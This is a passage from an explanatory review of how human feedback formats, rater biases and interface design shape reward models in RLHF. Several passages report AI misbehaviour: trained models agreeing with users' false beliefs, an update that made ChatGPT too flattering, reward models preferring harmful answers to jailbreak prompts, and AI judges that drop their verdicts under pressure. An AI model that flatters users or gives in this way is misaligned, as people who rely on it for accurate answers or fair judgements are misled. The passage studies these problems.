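Comparisons also don't record how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students about college and can mention Pell Grants, which help low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are well off and find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1 to each of them, while it is worth 10 to each of the other 20%. On average, mentioning the grants is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But 80% of users prefer an answer that leaves the grants out, so a reward model trained on their comparisons scores that answer higher, by a margin of 1.39.

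A reward model trained on ratings learns the average instead, so it would favour mentioning the grants if everyone used the rating scale in the same way. Reward models would then learn opposite preferences from the two formats, even though each user reported the same values in both. Averages aren't always better, since they give a lot of influence to people with extreme preferences. But a developer who wants them generally can't get them from comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of the averages from comparisons alone, however many there are. Comparisons do preserve that order when hidden context affects every answer in the same random way, much like raters clicking the wrong button.

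Their remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer. They tested it on the same Anthropic data, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The text of the answer explained 77% to 89% of the variation in predicted scores for models trained on one of these criteria, but only 53% for a model trained on both. Developers can treat a low figure like this as a sign that raters may be using different criteria, even if nobody recorded which criterion each rater used.

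The researchers also tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary model trained on both criteria preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. A model that predicted a range of scores did so 32% of the time when the researchers used its average score. This fell to 13% when they used the bottom of the range, which penalises answers that might be very bad by some criterion. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The improvement came from a decision to be cautious, which the developer makes rather than the raters.

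### How training can enlarge a shared bias

Training an AI system on the reward model's scores can turn a modest lean among raters into a habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this for sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief. They assume that training finds the best trade-off between earning a high reward and staying close to the original model. The trained model then gives each answer with a probability proportional to

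original probability × exp(k × reward)

where k is the strength of optimisation.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model agrees with it 30% of the time. Raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correction by 60% to 40%, which gives it a reward margin of 0.41. The trained model agrees this often:

| Strength of optimisation (k) | Answers that agree |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
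| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 96% |

If the original model had agreed only 1% of the time, the figure at k = 5 would be 7%. Training amplifies what the original model already does, so a model that assigns high probability to the correct answer is much less vulnerable.

The result holds provided that, among the original model's own answers to a prompt, agreement is positively correlated with exp(k × reward). When optimisation is weak, this means that agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. A few agreeing answers with exceptionally high rewards can be enough when optimisation is strong, even if corrections have a higher average reward.

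Even if raters usually prefer agreement, the reward model may not give it a higher average reward. Suppose an agreeing answer beats each of nine dull corrections 60% of the time but loses to one excellent correction 98% of the time. The corrections then have a slightly higher average reward, because the one large loss outweighs the nine narrow wins, so weak optimisation would reduce sycophancy.

To find out how often the condition holds, Shapira and colleagues had a model write 128 answers to each of many factual questions, 64 endorsing a user's mistake and 64 correcting it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-N selection chose more sycophantic answers as the number of candidates grew, and on the others it chose less sycophantic ones. The test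 is good evidence for the mechanism, but the model was told to agree or disagree, so its answers may differ from what it would normally say. The theory also assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation.

Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the bias is worse when the person who writes the prompt also rates the answers, because that person may share the misconception. If so, a thumbs-up from an ordinary user would encourage more sycophancy than a choice by an independent rater.

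A developer could subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy, but applying it requires a reliable way to detect agreement. The same calculation applies to length, confidence or any other quality that raters overvalue, but the developer would need to know about each one.

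The effect can be large. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) simulated raters who preferred an answer containing a known reasoning error to the correct one three times out of four. Training on these preferences reduced a language model's accuracy from 42.4% to 1.8%. When the simulated raters chose each answer equally often, the model's accuracy after training was 47.9%.

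### Modelling the rater

Instead of taking raters' answers at face value, developers can try to model how raters produce them. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, some of which may be unstated:

P(choosing option c) = exp(β × reward of c) / sum of exp(β × reward) over all options

The number β measures how rational the person is. When β is zero, they choose at random, and the higher β is, the more reliably they choose the best option. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

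The main task is to specify the options the person was choosing between. In a comparison, these are the two answers on the screen. Someone who switches off a robot could have let it carry on, so the choice shows that they preferred it to stop. When someone rewards or punishes a robot, Jeon and colleagues take the alternative to be the behaviour that the person expected. By that logic, a thumbs-down means "worse than I expected", and a user who is used to excellent answers may give a good answer a thumbs-down. Jeon and colleagues warn that if the developer assumes the wrong options, the inferred reward may be wrong.

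Ratings don't fit this scheme well. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes a rating as a choice among the numbers on the scale, but all of those numbers refer to the same behaviour and so to the same reward. To connect a 4 with a higher reward than a 2, a developer who models the rater still needs a theory of how people use scales.

β matters most when a developer combines formats. If 75% of people choose A over B, the reward difference is 1.10 when β = 1 and 2.20 when β = 0.5, because inconsistent raters need a bigger difference to produce the same split. Using the same β for an easy format and a hard one misjudges at least one of them.

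In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) estimated β separately for demonstrations, comparisons and decisions to stop a robot. They gave each simulated person a known goal, observed how consistently the person's feedback served it, and used the resulting β to infer unknown goals. In simple navigation tasks, this worked nearly as well as knowing the true β and, when feedback was very noisy, much better than assuming β = 1.

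Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose the true reward difference between two options is 1 and the person picks the worse one. With β = 1, this mistake has a 27% probability, so it is only weak evidence against the true reward. With β = 5, the probability is 0.7%, so the system treats the same mistake as strong evidence that the person wants something else.

Ghosal and colleagues also tested the method with seven people, who gave demonstrations using controls that were deliberately hard to use. Fitting β improved what the system learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting β was especially helpful when the system could choose which kind of feedback to request. *MAVRL* (2026) extends this approach by learning a single reward from several types of feedback, with a separate probability formula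 for each.

But a fitted β mainly corrects for noise. In a comparison, changing β scales the reward difference without changing which answer is preferred, so it can't undo a format that makes raters overweight accuracy. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, fitting β helped when people were short-sighted or focused on extreme moments, but not when they were too optimistic. With some biases, all the candidate rewards explained the behaviour about equally well. Applying the method to chatbots would also require giving raters someone else's goal, for example by telling them to judge only whether the legal deadline is right. A β estimated that way might not apply to their own judgements of warmth. Liu, Shi and Sun add that one number per rater is too crude, since the same person may be reliable on some kinds of prompt but not others.

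Horter and colleagues let β vary from label to label, giving a lower β to choices that an AI judge rated as more likely to reflect a reasoning error. With the same three-to-one preference for errors, the trained model was right 67.6% of the time instead of 1.8%. Lowering β equally for all labels didn't help, because the biased labels still outnumbered the others three to one.

The method's success depended on how well the judge recognised each type of bias. On the 21 types that the judge recognised with more than 85% accuracy, the trained model improved by over 80 percentage points. On the four types where the judge was close to guessing, it improved by at most one point. For some types the judge's scores tended to be backwards, and Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each type to find and reverse those scores. Every question had an answer that the researchers considered correct,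 so they could call the other choice a bias. A choice between a warm answer and an accurate one has no correct option to check against.

### Values or errors?

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes learning a model of raters' biases as an ambitious approach. It is difficult partly because one can't tell from behaviour alone which part of it is bias. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits behaviour into a reward (what the person wants) and a planner (how the person turns wants into actions), and shows that any reward can explain any behaviour if one assumes a suitable planner.

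Take a rater who always picks the longer answer. At least three explanations fit:

- The rater likes long answers and chooses perfectly.
- The rater wants accurate answers and mistakes length for accuracy.
- The rater hates long answers and always chooses the opposite of what they want.

The last one is absurd, but it predicts the same clicks. Reversing the sign of both β and the rewards in the choice formula leaves every probability unchanged, so no number of comparisons can rule it out.

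Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, doesn't resolve this ambiguity. One of the simplest explanations is that the person chooses perfectly and wants exactly what they picked, which rules out any mistakes. The explanation with all the values reversed is about as simple as the true one. To choose between these explanations, a developer has to make assumptions about what people want or how they make mistakes, and those assumptions can't come from observation alone.

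Intervening can sometimes help when observing users' choices isn't enough. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated users who repeatedly choose between options and learn from the results. Suppose an option succeeds 60% of the time, but a user mistakes a quarter of its failures for successes. The user perceives a success rate of 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 70%, and behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option succeeds 70% of the time. The paper proves that nobody can tell two such users apart by their choices alone.

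They then considered confirmation bias, in which the more certain users already are, the more they discount failures. If the system makes the user's favoured option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user gives up on it, while a strongly biased one keeps choosing it. This test doesn't always work for a fixed bias like the one in the example. It also requires failures that the experimenter can define, and a rater who prefers a warm answer to an accurate one hasn't failed in that sense.

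People often agree in their assumptions about one another's errors. Hardly anyone would conclude from Nisbett and Wilson's experiment that shoppers value stockings for being on the right. A developer can likewise safely assume that raters who favour the left-hand answer don't value it for being on the left, and correct for the bias. People have no comparable agreement about a rater who gives accuracy more weight when choosing than when matching, so a model that treats one of the two weights as the error presupposes what the rater values.

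## Which changes to the interface help, and what do they cost?

A developer can keep the formula and try to change how people answer so that their answers fit it. The developer can also make judging easier, give raters more ways to answer, or let an AI do the judging.

### Teaching raters to fit the formula

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which a van drives across a grid. A move on an ordinary road subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1, and reaching the destination adds 50 and ends the game. Participants learned these values, then compared pairs of short clips of the van driving.

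Suppose the van starts five moves from its destination. In clip A, it drives three moves straight towards the destination. In clip B, it drives three moves directly away and picks up a coin on the last one.

| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Score during the clip | −3 | −3 + 1 = −2 |
| Moves still needed | 2 | 8 |
| Best possible final score | −3 − 2 + 50 = 45 | −2 − 8 + 50 = 40 |

A clip's partial return is the score earned during it, and B's is 1 point higher. Regret measures how far the driving fell short of the best available. It is 0 for A and 5 for B, so A is better by this measure. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 73% of people will choose B if it uses partial return, and that 99% will choose A if it uses regret.

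Most methods for learning from such clips assume that raters choose by partial return. If a rater picks A because the van is driving sensibly, such a method attributes the choice to the only difference in score, the coin, and learns that coins are bad.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of moving people towards either partial return or regret. They displayed the measure next to each clip, trained people to calculate it, or changed only the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To target partial return, they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and to target regret, they asked which "reflects better decision-making". The table compares each group with a control group.

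| Change | Measure | Did choices move towards it? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Display | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Training | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | No | Yes |
| New question | Partial return | Slightly | Yes |
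| New question | Regret | No clear change | Yes |

Displaying the measure worked even though nobody told participants to use it. But a developer can display it only if they already know the true reward, in which case they don't need raters.

Training worked in the original game, partly because it changed the task. After practising with feedback, participants answered a question with a right answer (which path had the highest "score so far" or the "highest biggest possible final score") instead of saying which path they preferred.

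Even raters who follow the rule closely can produce a worse reward model, as the group trained on partial return did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness of partial return. If both clips last three moves, adding 2 points to every move doesn't change the difference between their scores. But it turns a penalty of 1 per move into a reward of 1, so the van would earn the most by driving forever. Only pairs whose clips differ in length can rule out this error, and just 72 of the 500 pairs did.

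Training in regret didn't carry over to a new spaceship game with different rewards. The researchers suspect that learning a difficult calculation and then a second game tired people out. On a seven-point scale, the regret group found it harder to focus than the partial-return group (2.4 against 1.2) and rated their ability to work out the measure lower (4.6 against 6.0). These differences support the explanation, but 2.4 is close to "very easy". There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people's choices already fitted regret fairly well. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead.

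Changing the question takes almost no effort, but its effects are small and hard to predict. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to a random place, a question designed to favour a third measure instead moved people significantly towards judging by regret.

Trained participants needed about half an hour, twice as long as untrained ones. The researchers discarded the data of 19 of 49 people in the original training experiment and 33 of 60 in the question experiment, because these participants misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention. That left only nine or ten people per group, so the results depend heavily on a few individuals. The results are also of limited relevance to ordinary chatbot training, where people usually judge one answer at a time and the measures barely differ. The researchers expect their approach to be more useful for AI systems that carry out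 long tasks.

### Does steering change the values?

One objection is that a developer who teaches raters how to choose will get back the developer's own values. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they try to change only how people turn what they want into a choice, not what they want. In their lottery example, someone can believe both that winning is better than losing, which partial return measures, and that buying the ticket was a mistake, which regret measures. A developer who asks about each learns more than one who asks about either alone.

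This is a good reply when the developer knows which question the rater answered and interprets the answer accordingly. A neutral question such as "Which do you prefer?" doesn't avoid the problem either, because it leaves each rater to choose a standard.

The experiments can't show that people's values stay the same, because the researchers supplied the values and participants had no prior view of what a coin was worth. When the researchers asked how often participants agreed with the rule they had learned, the average was 6.3 out of 7 for regret but 4.2 for partial return. The partial return group followed the rule anyway, so their choices partly reflected compliance.

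The reply's distinction between expressing a preference and changing it may also be too sharp. Wu cites research in which people unknowingly defended a choice that had been swapped with their own, then carried it over into later choices. Reversing people's political answers also shifted their voting intentions. These experiments used deception rather than training, but they suggest that giving an answer can affect what a person later prefers.

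### What are the raters for?

Whether steering is a problem depends on why the developer is asking raters. Coyne distinguishes three roles: raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about facts or a community's views, or have authority to decide as representatives of the public. The two kinds of evidence call for different designs.

| What raters do | Coyne's example | Whom to ask | What disagreement means |
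|---|---|---|---|
| Stand in for the designer | Should the tone be excited or neutral? | People who judge as the designer would | Someone has misapplied the standard |
| Give evidence about facts | Is this medication dose correct? | People who know the subject | Someone is wrong |
| Give evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat certain song lyrics? | A representative sample | The community is divided |
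| Exercise authority | Should the model say who won the 2020 US election? | A random, representative group | The group needs a fair way to decide |

Training raters with worked examples makes sense if they stand in for the designer. OpenAI took this approach with InstructGPT. It said it was aligning the model to its researchers' preferences, and it favoured labellers who agreed with them. If raters are supposed to have authority of their own, the same training removes the independence that gives their answers any weight. Coyne also warns that a company could present its raters as independent while controlling the result, and so appear less responsible for harm than it is.

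The roles don't settle every case. Coyne accepts that there is a fact about who won the election, but argues that deciding whether a model should discuss it requires democratic input. Someone who thinks a chatbot should always state such facts would put the question in a different row.

Coyne mainly recommends splitting feedback by attribute and designing each part for its role. For the tenant's deposit question, people who know the law could check the deadline, while the company's standard could determine how friendly the letter should be. He cites evidence that rating each attribute separately can work better than giving one overall rating. This requires more raters, more computing, and a decision about how much each attribute should count. That decision again raises the question of whose judgement the raters are supplying.

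### Breaking long answers into claims

*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface meant to make long texts easier to compare. It uses GPT-4 to break each answer into short claims, each containing one piece of information. It fades claims that seem less relevant to the user's question and draws lines between similar claims in the two answers. The full text stays available, and raters can open or close the list of claims.

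The researchers recruited 160 people, who each judged five pairs of answers with this interface and five with an ordinary one. The pairs came from data that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic, and a judgement counted as accurate if it matched the existing label. Accuracy was 66.3% with the new interface and 61.6% with the ordinary one. The gain rose from 4.7 percentage points to 6.4 when the researchers left out people who were completely certain. Judgements took an average of 18 seconds longer with the new interface.

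That is a good tradeoff if the gain is real. If errors were independent, a majority vote of three people using the ordinary interface would reach about 67%, but two more people would have to read both answers.

The existing labels are a weak standard, however, since Anthropic's own researchers often disagreed with its crowdworkers. The interface may have brought people closer to the crowdworkers' view rather than to a better one. The study used only ten pairs and excluded questions requiring specialist knowledge, where checking individual claims might help most. It also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the extra 18 seconds. Telling people to take longer with the ordinary interface would have been a useful comparison.

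Shi and colleagues also tested a version without the links and a version without the fading on 36 more people. Accuracy was highest with the full interface (66.7%, against 65.7% without links and 63% without fading), but each figure comes from only about 108 judgements, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

Breaking an answer into claims can hide qualities of the whole. A friendly letter to a landlord might become "The tenant has moved out" and "The tenant requests the deposit", which lose the friendly tone. The claims may also all be correct even if the argument connecting them isn't. Shi and colleagues say that their interface doesn't suit judgements of tone, style or coherence, and one participant warned that people who didn't read the whole text could miss the overall impression.

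The AI also influences what raters notice. If it treats a warning about toxic gas as only loosely related to a question about cleaning a bathroom, it will fade the most important sentence. Links could lead raters to focus even more on points that both answers cover, but a claim with no link might also stand out. The study tested neither possibility.

### Letting raters say they can't tell

An opt-out button lets people avoid reporting preferences they don't have. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that datasets of human preferences rarely allow indifference, because it seems to provide no useful information about the two answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues offered a "can't tell" button but discarded those responses. In the original training experiment, the control group used it for 27 of 500 pairs, compared with three for people trained on partial return and nine for those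 trained on regret. The training gave people a rule for choosing, whether or not their choice reflected a preference.

Separate buttons for "both bad" and "cannot judge" would preserve a distinction that a combined button loses. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an audit in which annotators could choose A, B, "Tie" or "Both bad / cannot judge". The last option covers both pairs where the model has failed and pairs that need a different rater, such as someone who knows the relevant legal deadline.

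Opting out is also an easy way to avoid thinking. In 2002, Jon Krosnick and colleagues analysed nine experiments in which some survey questions included a "no opinion" option. People with less education chose it more often, and it was chosen more often on questions near the end of a survey. Offering it didn't make the remaining answers more reliable. Some people who chose it probably had an opinion that would have taken effort to report. A developer could reduce this by asking for a reason, such as "I don't know the subject" or "I see no difference", so that opting out takes about as much work as answering.

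### Checking raters with repeated and known items

Repeating items can reveal unstable answers, but Ghafouri and colleagues' diagnostics suggest that finding the cause takes other checks. Wu recommends building in consistency checks when collecting preferences, or having raters state their criteria before they choose.

Such checks need many repeats to be reliable. Suppose a careful rater gives the same answer to a repeated pair 80% of the time, and a guesser does so 50% of the time. With ten repeats and a pass mark of eight, 5% of guessers would pass, but 32% of careful raters would fail. With 40 repeats and a pass mark of 27, about 2% of guessers would pass and about 2% of careful raters would fail. A rater who does only 100 comparisons would then spend 40 of them on checks.

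Another approach is to mix in "golden questions", whose answers the developer already knows. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) represents a rater's effort by the rationality number β, and argues that a good system should encourage raters to bring β close to 1. This suits questions about facts, but for questions of taste the "known" answer is somebody's preference, and paying raters to match it rewards them for reporting that person's preference instead of their own. Bonuses also can't remove the inconsistency that arises when two answers are almost equally good.

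### Asking in more than one format

Combining feedback formats can preserve information that a single format would lose. For *Command A* (2025), a language model from Cohere, annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5 and could mark common failures. They then chose the better answer and said whether it was better by a little or a lot. The scores can show that both answers were poor, the failure labels suggest why, and the choice can separate answers with the same score.

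Cohere used these judgements to compare models. It found that the detailed preference scale didn't change the ranking of models but helped annotators feel confident in their answers. A detailed scale can therefore be worth using for the annotators' sake, even if the developer later merges its categories. A drawback of the task order is that scoring the answers first probably makes people more likely to choose in line with their scores, as with Nvidia's annotators.

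### Showing raters what an AI thinks

Saunders and colleagues found that AI-written critiques helped raters spot planted flaws. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara tested AI help on a task with less definite answers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025). They asked 410 people to label the themes in quotes from community discussions about health and local problems. Only some of the people saw labels suggested by an AI model.

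The AI's suggestions didn't save time. On the main set of quotes, people averaged 54 seconds per quote without suggestions, while the assisted groups averaged between 66 and 91 seconds but also had to answer an extra question about the suggestions. People with suggestions were more confident and often adopted the AI's labels, which changed the overall pattern of answers. They didn't fail more comprehension checks, so they weren't simply being careless. AI models appeared to perform better when Schroeder and colleagues graded them using the assisted labels.

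The researchers tested suggested labels rather than critiques, and critiques might leave people more room to disagree. Still, the two studies together suggest that developers should show raters AI help for claims they can check and withhold it for matters of taste. Developers could also ask raters to record their own judgement before they see the AI's, and measure how much the AI changed it.

### Buttons for ordinary users

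Feedback from ordinary users can affect training on a large scale. In 2025, OpenAI reported that an update had made ChatGPT too flattering, and that one cause was a new reward signal based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

For *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), Frik, Bernd and colleagues inspected 40 products with AI features, asked 24 experts at eBay to evaluate some of them, and tested a new design with 13 eBay users. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons mostly did better than the alternatives. A five-star scale seemed needlessly detailed, and one user complained of "too many shades of gray". But users didn't always think of clicking thumbs-down to report serious harm, and some looked for a separate reporting option.

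Users also disagreed about whether the thumbs referred to a single item or to the whole AI feature, even when the feature had produced only one item. Frik and colleagues recommend labels that make this clear, a short list of common problems, and an optional text box. They advise against labels such as "Helpful" and "Not helpful", since these could make people think about usefulness or appearance and overlook problems such as bias.

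These changes should make a click easier to interpret, but the study measured whether people understood and liked the design, not whether their feedback trained a better model. Participants also responded to imagined problems in a paid interview, and real users have less reason to fill in a form. The design does nothing about users who reward flattery because they enjoy it.

### Replacing the rater with an AI

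AI judges are cheap and don't get bored, but they can be inconsistent in other ways. Wu asked fifteen models to choose between two answers, then told them they had chosen the other one. Nine accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time.

Most models could check their earlier reasoning, which was still in the conversation. When Wu had the models give a choice without reasons, four of the fifteen accepted the false statement significantly more often. For DeepSeek-R1, the acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models rejected the statement almost every time in both versions.

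Models gave in much more often to open pressure than to a calm misstatement of their choice. Wu correctly stated the model's choice but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. Among the thirteen models with valid results, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. This matters less for automated training, where nobody argues with the judge after it has answered, than when a person reviews the verdicts in conversation or an answer contains text meant to persuade the judge. Several of the fifteen models were small or already old by 2026.

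AI judges' verdicts can also change with the format. *TrustJudge* (2025) found that a judge could give one answer a lower score than another, yet prefer it when comparing the two directly. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found such conflicts widespread, though less common in leading models such as GPT-5-Chat.

AI judges contribute to the problem by giving many answers the same score. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested twelve judges and found that their scores bunched near the top of the scale and varied when the judge scored the same answer again. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of answers, both by scoring each answer and by comparing the two directly. In 3,662 pairs, it gave both answers the same score even though one was better by the reference standard.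 When it compared the answers in those pairs directly, it picked a winner 97.9% of the time and achieved 78.5% accuracy, so it could evidently detect differences that its scores didn't reflect.

In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of this inconsistency in five openly available models. They traced which internal components affected a rating from 1 to 5 and which affected a yes-or-no verdict on the same text. The two formats shared a set of components in the middle and later layers, but separate components near the end turned the judgement into a number or a word. Disabling the shared set destroyed the models' ability to judge. In four of the five models, disabling the shared set damaged general knowledge no more than disabling a random set of the same size.

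If this holds more widely, developers could bypass the format by reading an AI judge's verdict from the shared components. But most of the tasks were simple, such as judging grammar or whether two sentences meant the same thing. For one of the models, the method failed to recover the judgement on the task closest to rating chatbot answers. Developers have no equivalent method for people, whose judgement itself seems to change when they see two answers instead of one.

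*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that researchers put too much weight on inconsistency, because it occurs mostly on close pairs, which often matter least for ranking models. This is reasonable for a leaderboard, where many clear wins determine the order, but less reassuring for training. When Wu deliberately flipped labels, flipping those on close pairs damaged the reward model most.

A judge's consistency also doesn't determine whose values it applies. In Coyne's terms, an AI judge can stand in for the designers if its verdicts match theirs, and it can supply evidence about facts it knows. But raters' authority comes from being a fair sample of the public, and an AI isn't a member of the public. Coyne describes an alternative, Collective Constitutional AI, in which a representative group chooses written principles and an AI applies them to individual answers. The group keeps its authority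 and has far fewer judgements to make, but its members have to state their values in general terms, without seeing which answers the principles will favour.
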